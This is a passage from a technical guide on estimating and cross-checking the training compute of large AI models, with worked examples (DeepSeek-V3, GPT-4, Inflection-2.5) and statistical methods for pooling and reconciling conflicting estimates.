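The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) discloses enough to estimate the model's compute in more than one way. V3 is an open mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.3e24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800s. Instead of guessing the utilisation to get a second estimate, the estimator can work out what utilisation would make the two sets of figures agree:

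Implied utilisation = parameter-token estimate ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed)

An H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89e14 FLOP/s, so the chips could have performed at most 9.5e24 FLOP in that time. The implied utilisation is 3.3e24 / 9.5e24, or 35%. This is plausible, since it falls within Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50% and is at the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers.

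DeepSeek later published its own measurement, a utilisation of 38.9%, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The difference comes from attention, which the simple formula partly leaves out. The paper counts about 250 billion FLOP per token, while the formula gives 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion. Using 250 billion gives 3.7e24 FLOP for the whole run and an implied utilisation of 39%, which matches the measurement. The paper also gives a figure of 43.7%, which is for the same work by the chips but includes attention calculations that a text-predicting model doesn't need.

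The choice of peak speed matters more. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and the H800's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. The implied utilisation is only 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. An outsider who knew about the 8-bit training and applied a typical utilisation of 39% to that peak would get 7.4e24 FLOP, more than twice the parameter-token estimate.

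Checking the implied utilisation is a very good way to catch some mistakes. If someone used V3's 671 billion total parameters instead of its active ones, the parameter-token estimate would be 6.0e25 FLOP, and the chips would have needed to run at over 600% of their peak speed. A value well above 60% is also suspicious, because large runs don't normally get that high.

Low utilisation values are harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for steady pre-training on newer Nvidia chips, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A figure near 20% may therefore be correct, or the chip-hours may cover stages that the token count leaves out. For V3, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours includes 119,000 for training on longer texts and 5,000 for later training. Using this total would lower the implied utilisation only from 35% to 33%, but the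 error would be larger for a model with more training after the first stage.

The check can't detect a wrong token count. DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million. DeepSeek probably calculated its total chip-hours this way, so both estimates depend on the 14.8 trillion figure. If the true count were 20 trillion, both estimates would be too low by the same proportion and the implied utilisation would still be 35%.

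The widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million adds no evidence about V3's compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so dividing the cost by $2 only recovers the chip-hours. Dividing by a different price gives the wrong number of hours. At $1.50, for example, the result is 3.7 million, a third more than DeepSeek reported.

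Erben and colleagues compared parameter-token and hardware-time estimates for 23 models with enough public information to make both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A much larger gap is a reason to recheck the definitions and inputs.

### GPT-4's two estimates share a source

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count, token count or training compute. Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 FLOP from the chips and training time. The usual chip count is about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, which Erben and colleagues attribute to a 2023 article by Patel and Wong of SemiAnalysis. The usual duration is 90 to 100 days, the range used by Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. With 95 days, the A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12e14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 33%, the estimate is:

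25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12e14 × 0.33 = 2.1e25 FLOP

The figures usually quoted for GPT-4 are about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which give 6 × 2.8e11 × 1.3e13 = 2.2e25 FLOP.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the parameter and token counts come from the same SemiAnalysis article as the chip count. It does show that the leaked figures are consistent with one another and imply a realistic utilisation, which makes a misquoted number less likely. But anyone who had the wrong parameter and token counts could have worked out a chip count and duration to fit them, and the estimates would agree just as well.

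The two estimates should therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence. More articles quoting 25,000 A100s wouldn't help unless they drew on a separate source. Purchase records for the chips or a statement from OpenAI would help.

### Estimates that inherit another estimate's error

When Inflection AI announced its Inflection-2.5 model, it said that training had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Multiplying by the estimate for GPT-4 gives:

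0.4 × 2.1e25 = 8.4e24 FLOP

Any error in the GPT-4 estimate produces the same percentage error in the Inflection-2.5 estimate. If GPT-4 used 3.0e25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 used 1.2e25. Inflection-2.5 exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold if GPT-4 used more than 2.5e25 FLOP, which is only 19% above the estimate.

It's also unclear how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute, and the announcement didn't give the figure it used. Inflection may have got its "40%" by dividing its own compute by a public estimate for GPT-4. If that estimate was about 2.1e25, multiplying 40% by 2.1e25 recovers Inflection's own figure, even if the GPT-4 estimate was wrong. If Inflection used some other number, the result is off by the ratio between that number and 2.1e25.

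Epoch AI recorded 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5 instead of 8.4e24. Inflection had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for the earlier Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute because it scored better. This assumption is reasonable but could be wrong, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The figure recorded for Inflection-2.5 is based on Inflection-2's, so the match between them doesn't confirm either one.

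Chains like this can run through several models. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it describes as probably similar to GPT-4. It then suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of 3.5 Sonnet, and reasons that Opus 4, being larger, used more compute than Sonnet 4. Its estimate is 1.5e26 FLOP, with a range of 5e25 to 2e26. Lee used the GPT-4 estimate to calculate that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could perform 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. If GPT-4 took twice as much compute as estimated, the number would be 11 or 12.

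### Circularity in benchmark estimates

A benchmark estimate starts from test scores, but it also depends on other models' compute figures, because those figures determine the curve that converts scores into compute. If they are all 20% too low, every estimate from the curve will be 20% too low. The error is small when the comparison models are open ones with published parameter and token counts. It could be large if the estimator adds closed models such as GPT-4, because the benchmark estimate would then partly depend on the leak about chips and parameters that it was being used to check.

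Adding models whose compute came from an earlier benchmark estimate is worse, because those models lie on or near the curve that produced their figures. If an estimator fits a curve to six models with known compute and then adds six whose compute came from that curve, the typical distance between the points and the curve falls by about 30% on the log scale. The method then looks more accurate, although there is no new evidence.

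The choice of comparison models involves a less obvious circularity. Epoch AI left out models less efficient than Llama 3 because it expected the closed models to be more efficient, but nobody can measure a closed model's efficiency without knowing its compute. The expectation may well be correct, but it affects the compute estimate.

Published estimates may already include benchmark evidence. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0e25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines a benchmark estimate with hardware details. Its estimate for Mistral Large 2 uses benchmarks, details of the training cluster and information about the original Mistral Large, whose compute was estimated from a reported cost. Averaging either figure with a new benchmark estimate counts the test scores twice.

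### Draw up a source table

A source table shows these connections. Each estimate gets a row that lists what it counts, its inputs and where each input first appeared. The last column takes the most work, because news articles often cite other articles and the estimator has to follow the citations back to the developer, leak or assumption the number came from. Shared assumptions belong in that column too, because two analysts who both take their utilisation from Epoch AI's typical range will make the same error if that range is wrong.

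| Estimate | What it counts | Inputs | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, parameter-token: 3.3e24 | Pre-training | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V3, hardware-time: 3.7e24 | Pre-training | 2.664 million chip-hours, 39% utilisation | DeepSeek's chip-hours, Epoch AI's typical range |
| DeepSeek-V3, cost | All training stages | $5.576 million, $2 per chip-hour | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
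| GPT-4, hardware-time: 2.1e25 | Unclear | 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days, 33% utilisation | SemiAnalysis leak |
| GPT-4, parameter-token: 2.2e25 | Unclear | 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion tokens | SemiAnalysis leak |
| Inflection-2.5: 8.4e24 | Unclear | 40% of GPT-4's 2.1e25 | Inflection, SemiAnalysis leak |

To use the table, the estimator crosses out one original source at a time and sees which estimates remain. Both GPT-4 estimates and the Inflection-2.5 estimate depend on the SemiAnalysis leak, and all three V3 rows depend on DeepSeek's own statements. The reliance on DeepSeek is less worrying because V3's weights are public and anyone can count its active parameters, but outsiders still have to trust DeepSeek on the number of tokens.

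Estimates that depend on all the same inputs should count as one estimate when combined. If they share only some inputs, the estimator can keep both but has to account for the correlation between their errors.

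## Combine the estimates into one range

An estimator can pool several estimates of a model's training compute, or merge them into one distribution with a single central value and range, if they all count the same thing. The right method depends on whether the errors are related and whether all the estimates could be right at once. *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) concluded that "no single process is best in all circumstances".

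The examples below use an invented closed model with four estimates: 2e25 FLOP ×/÷ 3 from parameters and tokens, 4e25 ×/÷ 2 from hardware and time, 3e25 ×/÷ 3 from cost, and 8e25 ×/÷ 5 from benchmarks.

### Precision weighting

If the errors are independent, the estimator can average the logarithms of the estimates, giving each a weight of 1/sigma²:

Pooled log10(compute) = sum of (weight × log10(estimate)) ÷ sum of weights

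Pooled sigma = 1 / √(sum of weights)

| Estimate | Log10 | 90% factor range | Sigma | Weight (1/sigma²) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-token: 2e25 | 25.30 | ×/÷ 3 | 0.290 | 11.9 | 20% |
| Hardware-time: 4e25 | 25.60 | ×/÷ 2 | 0.183 | 29.9 | 50% |
| Cost: 3e25 | 25.48 | ×/÷ 3 | 0.290 | 11.9 | 20% |
| Benchmark: 8e25 | 25.90 | ×/÷ 5 | 0.425 | 5.5 | 9% |

The weights add up to 59.2 and the weighted average of the logarithms is 25.54, so the pooled estimate is 3.5e25 FLOP. The pooled sigma is 1/√59.2 = 0.13, which gives a 90% range of ×/÷ 1.6, or 2.1e25 to 5.7e25. The hardware-time estimate gets half the total weight because each weight is 1/sigma², so halving sigma quadruples the weight.

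The pooled range is narrower than any of the four original ranges because it combines the information in all of them. Hill and Miller (2010), in *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity*, give the example of two laboratories, one of which makes 50 measurements and the other 100. Together they have 150 valid measurements, so the combined result should be more precise than either laboratory's own.

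Averaging the logarithms also stops the largest figure from dominating. A plain average of the four FLOP figures is 4.3e25, raised mostly by the benchmark estimate, which is the highest and least reliable of the four.

The pooled sigma does not depend on how far apart the estimates are. These four would pool to ×/÷ 1.6 even if one were a hundred times higher than the others, so an estimator should investigate conflicting estimates before pooling them.

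### Correlated errors

Estimates that share a source or an assumption tend to be wrong in the same direction. Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely their errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always match. For n estimates with the same sigma and the same correlation between every pair:

Pooled sigma = sigma × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Pooling four independent estimates, each with an uncertainty of ×/÷ 3, gives a combined uncertainty of ×/÷ 1.7. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, pooling multiplies the uncertainty on a log scale by √(2.5/4) = 0.79 instead of 0.5, so the combined uncertainty is ×/÷ 2.4.

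*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If n estimates have equal variance and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, that smaller number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ however many estimates there are.

| Correlation | Range from four ×/÷ 3 estimates | Equivalent number of independent estimates | Narrowest range possible with any number of estimates |
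|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×/÷ 1.7 | 4 | No limit |
| 0.2 | ×/÷ 2.0 | 2.5 | ×/÷ 1.6 |
| 0.5 | ×/÷ 2.4 | 1.6 | ×/÷ 2.2 |
| 0.8 | ×/÷ 2.8 | 1.2 | ×/÷ 2.7 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from four estimates to a thousand would narrow the range only from ×/÷ 2.4 to ×/÷ 2.2. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when sources are dependent.

The estimator can work out a rough correlation from the inputs that two estimates share. If everything else is independent:

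ρ = log10(k of the shared input)² / (log10(k₁) × log10(k₂))

Suppose the invented model's hardware-time and cost estimates use the same utilisation guess, which has a range of ×/÷ 1.7. The correlation between the two estimates is then 0.230² / (0.301 × 0.477) = 0.37.

When the estimates have different ranges, the pooled variance is the sum, over every pair of estimates i and j, of:

shareᵢ × shareⱼ × ρᵢⱼ × sigmaᵢ × sigmaⱼ

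The shares come from the precision-weighting table. The sum includes each estimate paired with itself, for which ρ is 1, and counts every other pair twice. If the hardware-time and cost estimates have a correlation of 0.37 and no other pair is correlated, the range for the invented model widens only from ×/÷ 1.6 to ×/÷ 1.7.

The pooled range is much wider if all four estimates are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is ×/÷ 2.1, slightly wider than the range of the hardware-time estimate alone. Choosing weights that account for the correlation narrows it to just under ×/÷ 2, but the benchmark estimate then gets a weight of −9%, so a higher benchmark estimate would lower the pooled estimate.

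Negative weights are mathematically valid, but using them requires knowing the correlations well, and an outsider rarely does. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) treats a negative weight as a sign of high correlation and recommends checking that estimate's correlations first. It also warns that there is no simple "most conservative" choice for many estimates, because the most cautious value for one correlation depends on the others (four estimates have six correlations).

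According to *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, the pooled distribution is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources, so it's a good idea to calculate the range with a few plausible correlations and report the widest one if the ranges differ much.

### When to multiply distributions and when to average them

Precision weighting is a special case of multiplying distributions. At each possible value of training compute, the estimator multiplies the probability densities (the heights of the curves), then rescales the result so the total probability is 1. Hill and Miller show that doing this with bell curves gives exactly the precision-weighted mean and sigma. Multiplication also works for curves of other shapes.

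The alternative is to average the heights of the curves, which statisticians call a linear pool. A Monte Carlo simulation multiplies distributions by drawing a value from every estimate and keeping the draws only when they nearly agree. It averages them by picking one estimate at random each time and drawing a value from it.

Multiplying the estimates' probability distributions is right when each estimate is separate evidence about the same number. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves this for observations that are independent once the true value is fixed. Estimates based on a chip count from satellite images and a token count from a technical report might qualify, since a mistake in one count doesn't affect the other.

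The linear pool, which averages probability distributions, is right for rival accounts when one of them may be wrong. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips according to one report and 40,000 according to another, the true number is unlikely to be 20,000. Each account's weight can be the probability that it is the correct one, an interpretation that Koliander and colleagues connect to averaging over competing statistical models.

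The logarithmic pool falls between these two methods. It averages the logarithms of the densities and then rescales the result. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes this as averaging the experts' evidence, whereas multiplying the distributions adds it. Two identical estimates of 3e25 ×/÷ 3 therefore stay at ×/÷ 3 in a logarithmic pool, as they do in a linear pool, but multiplying them narrows the range to ×/÷ 2.2.

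The three methods give very different widths for the invented model. The two pools below give all four estimates equal weight.

| Method | Central value | 90% range | Width | Chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 3.5e25 | 2.1e25 to 5.7e25 | ×/÷ 1.6 | 0.02% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.5e25 | 1.3e25 to 9.4e25 | ×/÷ 2.7 | 4% |
| Linear pool | 3.6e25 | 9.7e24 to 1.8e26 | About ×/÷ 4.4 | 12% |

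The central values are almost the same, so the choice of method matters only to people who use the range.

The linear pool is wide because it includes the disagreement between the estimates as well as their own errors. For two estimates with equal weight, its variance is the average of their variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between their centres. Hill and Miller object that averaging ignores that two laboratories independently found nearly the same result. Their objection is good when the estimates are independent, but it doesn't apply to two news articles that repeat the same leak.

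Many cases need both methods. Suppose a leaked chip count gives an estimate of 4e25 ×/÷ 2, benchmarks give 8e25 ×/÷ 5, and there is a 20% chance the leak is about a different model. If the leak is about this model, both estimates are evidence, and multiplying their distributions gives 4.5e25 ×/÷ 1.9, or 2.4e25 to 8.4e25. If it isn't, only the benchmark estimate applies. Averaging the distributions for the two cases, with weights of 80% and 20%, gives a central value of 4.7e25 and a range of 2.2e25 to 1.6e26. The doubt about the leak barely changes the centre or the low end, but it nearly doubles the high end.

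### Choosing between linear and logarithmic pools

Logarithmic pools give more influence to an analyst who considers something very unlikely. Suppose analyst A has good evidence that a model used at least 10^25 FLOP, and analyst B has good evidence that it used no more than 10^26:

| | Below 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Analyst B | 49% | 49% | 2% |
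| Linear pool | 25.5% | 49% | 25.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 14.4% | 71.2% | 14.4% |

Taken together, the analysts' estimates give good reason to favour the middle range, but the linear pool gives it no more probability than each analyst did alone. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this may be why logarithmic pools have typically outperformed linear ones on real data. That comparison concerns forecasts over a list of possible outcomes, so it may not apply to ranges for a quantity such as compute. The same work notes that linear pools often beat more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data.

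*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each pool is also inconsistent in one respect. With a logarithmic pool, but not a linear one, the answer depends on how the estimator divides up the possible values. Adding the last two columns of the table gives an 86% chance that the model is above 10^25 FLOP, but the logarithmic pool gives 88% if the analysts state only the chances that the model is above or below 10^25.

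The result of a linear pool depends on whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose the developer proves that the model used less than 10^26 FLOP. The middle range gets a 66% probability if the estimator pools first and then removes the excluded values, but 73% if each analyst removes them before pooling. The logarithmic pool gives 83% either way.

No formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians don't consider this a defect, arguing that a pooled distribution isn't one person's belief and doesn't have to behave like one. For rival accounts in a linear pool, the estimator should pool first and then remove the excluded values. This order automatically reduces the weight of any account that predicted worse by giving those values a high probability.

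### Medians

A mistake in one estimate can badly distort the result of any method above. If someone enters the hardware-time estimate as 4e26 instead of 4e25, precision weighting gives 1.1e26, more than three times the original result. The median of the four estimates, taken as the midpoint of the middle two on the log scale, rises only from 3.5e25 to 4.9e25.

This protection widens the range only slightly. If four independent estimates are all ×/÷ 3, their median has a range of about ×/÷ 1.8, compared with ×/÷ 1.7 for their mean. The bigger drawback is that the median gives a precise estimate no more weight than a rough one.

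That matters less when the estimates are of similar quality, as with Epoch AI's medians across benchmarks. A single benchmark might be misleading because the developer trained on similar questions, and taking the median limits its effect on the combined estimate.

The median over 20 benchmarks is less precise than the median of 20 independent estimates would be, because a model with unusually good training data will score well on most of the benchmarks, which pushes nearly all the estimates up together. The range should therefore stay at the ×/÷ 5 found in the tests on held-out models.

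### Hard bounds

Sometimes the estimator can rule values out completely. A developer can't have used more compute than its largest cluster could perform in the time available. Suppose the developer of the invented model had at most 10,000 H100s for at most 60 days. Using the 8-bit peak speed and a very high utilisation of 60%, the upper bound is:

10,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 2e15 × 0.6 = 6.2e25 FLOP

Multiplying the extreme values is correct for a bound, which has to hold even in the most extreme case, but not for a 90% range. A typical utilisation of 40% would give a lower figure that the developer could have exceeded.

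A bound changes a wide distribution far more than a narrow one. Multiplying the four estimates leaves about 3% of the probability above the bound of 6.2e25, so cutting off the probability above the bound lowers the top of the range only from 5.7e25 to 5.4e25. The linear pool has 23% of its probability above the bound, and doing the same there lowers the top from 1.8e26 to 5.6e25.

Lower bounds work the same way, and they should raise the central value above the bound. For Inflection-2.5, Epoch AI raised its estimate of 8.4e24 FLOP only to 1.0e25, the figure for the model's predecessor. If the original estimate had a range of ×/÷ 2 and the predecessor's figure were definitely a minimum, the median of the values above that minimum would be about 1.3e25.

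Few bounds are certain. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its cluster dataset lists details that can be used to calculate a bound, such as performance, hardware type and power draw, but Epoch AI often has to estimate them. Developers may also rent chips that no public record mentions. If a bound is doubtful, the estimator can keep some of the simulation draws above it, perhaps one in ten, instead of discarding them all.

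This also avoids a problem with multiplying distributions and with logarithmic pools. With both methods, if one estimate gives a value zero probability, the combined distribution does too, regardless of the other estimates. Koliander and colleagues call this a "veto property". For example, an analyst who gives zero probability to values outside 1e25 to 5e25 would rule out a true value of 6e25, even if every other estimate supported it.

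### A prior from similar models

Before seeing evidence about a particular model, an estimator knows roughly how much compute similar developers were using at the time. A distribution based on this knowledge is called a prior. The estimator can multiply it into the result as if it were another estimate.

Suppose the invented model came out in 2024. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes five language models from that year whose compute estimates Epoch marked as high-precision: GLM-4 at 1.2e25, Nemotron-4 340B at 1.8e25, Doubao-pro at 2.5e25, Grok-2 at 3.0e25 and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8e25. Their average on the log scale is 2.3e25, and their spread corresponds to a 90% range of about ×/÷ 2.1.

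That range is too narrow for a prior, because the list leaves out every model below 10^25. An estimator who used it unchanged would be assuming that the invented model is above the EU's threshold, which may be what they are trying to find out. A range of ×/÷ 5 is safer.

Adding a prior of 2.3e25 ×/÷ 5 to the four estimates lowers the pooled value from 3.5e25 to 3.4e25 and leaves the range at ×/÷ 1.6. With only the benchmark estimate of 8e25 ×/÷ 5, the same prior would lower the value to 4.3e25 and narrow the range to ×/÷ 3.1. A prior is therefore most useful when there is little other evidence, but a badly chosen one also does the most harm then.

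Estimates from different analysts may already include the same prior, and multiplying them would count it more than once. Koliander and colleagues give a correction that divides out the extra copies. For K bell curves on the log scale, it amounts to:

Pooled 1/sigma² = sum of each analyst's 1/sigma² − (K − 1) × 1/sigma² of the prior

If two analysts both start from a prior of ×/÷ 3 and reach ×/÷ 2 using separate evidence, subtracting the prior's weight once, because both estimates include it, gives a combined range of ×/÷ 1.7. Without the subtraction, the range would be ×/÷ 1.6. The central value needs the same subtraction, with each logarithm multiplied by its weight.

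### The case for keeping the best single estimate

Someone estimating compute could also use only the most reliable estimate instead of pooling them. This is similar to Epoch AI's preference for counting operations when a model's details are known.

For well-documented models, pooling adds almost nothing. If an estimate from published parameter and token counts has a range of ×/÷ 1.2, it gets 97% of the weight when pooled with an independent estimate of ×/÷ 3, and the range stays at ×/÷ 1.2. A single estimate is also easier to check, because a reader can follow one formula and update it when a better figure comes out.

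Unknown correlations are another reason to avoid pooling. Engineers who combine sensor readings use covariance intersection, which Koliander and colleagues describe as a form of logarithmic pooling designed not to understate the uncertainty of the combined result. They usually choose the weights that minimize the combined uncertainty. For a single number such as training compute, this puts all the weight on the estimate with the narrowest range. An estimator who knows nothing about the correlations therefore has a good argument for reporting the hardware-time estimate of 4e25 ×/÷ 2 alone.

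This argument relies on the narrowest range being accurate, and people tend to state ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the hardware-time estimate's true range is ×/÷ 4, not ×/÷ 2. Pooling all four independent estimates with the original weights would then give an error range of ×/÷ 2.2, which is wider than the calculated ×/÷ 1.6 but much narrower than the ×/÷ 4 from using the hardware-time estimate alone.

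Choosing the "best" estimate after seeing all four also makes it easy to pick a convenient one. An estimator who wants to use a single estimate should choose the method before calculating any results, and still calculate the others as a check.

For most open models, the parameter-token estimate is good enough on its own. Pooling is more useful for closed models, where every range is wide and at least some of the evidence is independent. The hardware-time estimate for the invented model had a range of ×/÷ 2, and pooling narrowed it to ×/÷ 1.7 even after allowing for the shared guess about utilisation.

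## Find out why estimates disagree

Two estimates of the same quantity rarely match, and a moderate gap is no cause for concern. If the gap is much larger than the stated ranges allow, at least one estimate contains a mistake or has too narrow a range, and pooling the estimates will hide the problem.

### Measure the gap

Suppose one estimate of a model's training compute is 2e25 FLOP and another is 1.2e26, each ×/÷ 2. To test whether they conflict, divide the gap between their logarithms by their combined sigma:

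Gap in combined sigmas = |log10(estimate₁) − log10(estimate₂)| / √(sigma₁² + sigma₂²)

The estimates differ by a factor of 6, or 0.778 in log10 units. Each estimate has a sigma of 0.183, so the combined sigma is 0.259 and the gap is 3.0 times that. If both ranges were right and the errors were independent, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 370 cases.

Precision weighting would still produce an estimate of 4.9e25 FLOP, with a narrow 90% range of 3.0e25 to 8.0e25 that excludes both original estimates.

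Chance alone produces a gap of 2 combined sigmas about one time in 22, which makes it a reasonable point to start checking. The ratio between the estimates at that point depends heavily on their ranges:

| 90% ranges of the two estimates | Combined sigma | Ratio at 2 combined sigmas |
|---|---|---|
| Both ×/÷ 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| Both ×/÷ 2 | 0.26 | 3.3 |
| Both ×/÷ 3 | 0.41 | 6.6 |
| ×/÷ 2 and ×/÷ 5 | 0.46 | 8.4 |
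| Both ×/÷ 10 | 0.86 | 52 |

Passing the test therefore means little when the ranges are wide. Epoch AI treats the "Speculative" records in its database as accurate to within a factor of 30. If that is a 90% range, two such estimates would conflict only if they differed by a factor of about 350 or more.

A gap between two estimates is more suspicious when they share inputs. An error in a shared input moves both estimates the same way and can't separate them, so the fault must lie in an input they don't share. If the estimates have correlation ρ, the combined sigma shrinks to √(sigma₁² + sigma₂² − 2ρ × sigma₁ × sigma₂). With ρ = 0.5, the gap in the example goes from 3.0 to 4.3 combined sigmas.

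### Check the inputs in order

The best remedy is to find the mistake. It makes sense to start with checks that take a few minutes and have definite answers, and leave matters of judgement until last.

| Order | What to compare | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition | Factor of 1.01 to 1.25 for later training, 1.2 to 4 for experiments |
| 2 | Number format | 2, or up to 4 on older chips |
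| 3 | Units | Exactly 2 for multiply-adds, 24 for hours and days, 10 for a slip in the exponent |
| 4 | Chip count | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| 5 | Duration | 2 to 3 |
| 6 | Utilisation | 1.3 to 1.7, or 3 for reinforcement learning |
| 7 | Algorithmic efficiency, for benchmark estimates | 2 to 5 |

For a parameter-token estimate, active parameters and training tokens replace steps 4 to 6. Confusing total with active parameters can matter more than everything else in the table, and for DeepSeek-V3 it causes an 18-fold error.

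The definition of training compute matters more for recent models. When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so an estimate that left out later stages was at most about 10% too low. Reasoning models changed this. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training compute started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match it after eight months of such growth, and an estimate of pre-training alone would then be half the true total. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that growth this fast probably couldn't last much more than another year.

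Analysts who agree on the chip and the number format can still use different peak speeds, so the peak speed needs checking too. For 8-bit training on the H800, Denain and Wu use 1.513e15 FLOP/s, while doubling the chip's 16-bit peak gives 1.98e15, which is about 1.3 times as high.

In the example, the analyst behind the 1.2e26 estimate might have assumed 8-bit numbers when the developer used 16-bit ones. Correcting this gives 6e25 FLOP and reduces the gap to 1.8 combined sigmas, which chance could explain.

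An estimator should check both estimates against the whole list, even if the two come to agree partway through. Checking only the figure they distrust, and stopping as soon as it matches the other, will make the estimates agree whether or not they are right.

### Widen the errors

Sometimes no fault turns up. Physicists often face this problem when laboratories disagree about a fundamental constant, and their standard remedy is the Birge ratio. It compares the scatter of the measurements with the scatter that their stated errors predict. For compute estimates on a log scale:

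Birge ratio = √( sum of (weight × (log10(estimate) − pooled log10)²) ÷ (n − 1) )

Here n is the number of estimates and the weights are those used in precision weighting. A ratio near 1 means the estimates scatter about as much as expected from their ranges. If the ratio is well above 1, the estimator multiplies every sigma by it and pools again. The committee that recommends values for the physical constants (CODATA) and the Particle Data Group both use this method, according to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024).

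With two estimates, the Birge ratio equals the gap between them measured in combined sigmas, which is 3.0 in the example. Scaling the sigmas by this ratio widens each estimate's range from ×/÷ 2 to ×/÷ 8. The pooled value stays at 4.9e25 FLOP, but its range widens from ×/÷ 1.6 to ×/÷ 4.4, or 1.1e25 to 2.1e26, which includes both estimates.

Even careful measurements can disagree by more than their stated uncertainties explain. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) gives a Birge ratio of 2.31 for 17 measurements of the Planck constant, although none is very far from the rest. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) gives a ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the gravitational constant. Compute estimates based on outsiders' guesses about a company's chips are unlikely to be more consistent.

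The four estimates for the invented model in the previous section have a Birge ratio of 0.72, so their ranges need no widening. If someone mistypes the hardware-time estimate as 4e26, the ratio rises to 2.6 and the pooled estimate becomes 1.1e26 ×/÷ 1.6, which is wrong. Widening the range to ×/÷ 3.5 leaves the central value at 1.1e26 and only just includes the correct pooled value of 3.5e25, so finding the typing error would be better.

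The Birge ratio is also noisy with so few estimates. Four independent estimates with correct ranges will produce a ratio above 1.6 about one time in twenty. Counting copies of the same estimate also distorts the ratio. If three articles repeat the 2e25 figure and the estimator enters all three, the ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.1 and the widened range shrinks from ×/÷ 4.4 to ×/÷ 2.1, even though the articles add no new evidence.

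A more basic objection is that widening the uncertainty does not change the central value. A Science 2.0 post about two conflicting measurements of a particle's mass complains that the correction is "evidently too large for a weighted average to have any meaning". The central value of 4.9e25 FLOP in the example has the same problem, because neither analyst has any evidence for that number in particular.

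Medical researchers who combine clinical trials generally prefer a random-effects model. It adds the same extra variance, tau², to every estimate instead of multiplying each error by the same factor:

New sigma² = old sigma² + tau²

One simple way to choose tau is to raise it until the Birge ratio, recalculated with the new sigmas, equals 1. When two estimates have equal ranges, the result is the same as with the Birge method. The methods differ when one estimate is much more precise. Suppose the estimates are 2e25 ×/÷ 1.5 and 1.2e26 ×/÷ 3:

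| Method | Share of weight on 2e25 | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88% | 2.5e25 | 1.7e25 to 3.6e25 |
| Birge ratio | 88% | 2.5e25 | 9.5e24 to 6.5e25 |
| Random effects | 56% | 4.4e25 | 1.0e25 to 1.9e26 |

The Birge method assumes that everyone understated their errors by the same proportion. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* considers this a poor fit for averages across laboratories, where the hidden errors can be very different. The hidden errors in a chip count and a benchmark score have even less in common. In simulations in *Bayesian model selection* (2021), the random-effects method's 95% ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time, even when the data followed the Birge assumption. The Birge method's ranges did far worse when the data followed the random-effects assumption.

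For training compute, random effects is usually the safer default, but it can be the wrong choice when the analyst has a good idea which estimate is off. If an estimate of 2e25 comes from published parameter and token counts and one of 1.2e26 comes from benchmarks, adding equal variance to both gives the better evidence less weight. It is more sensible to widen only the uncertainty on the benchmark estimate.

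### Report both accounts

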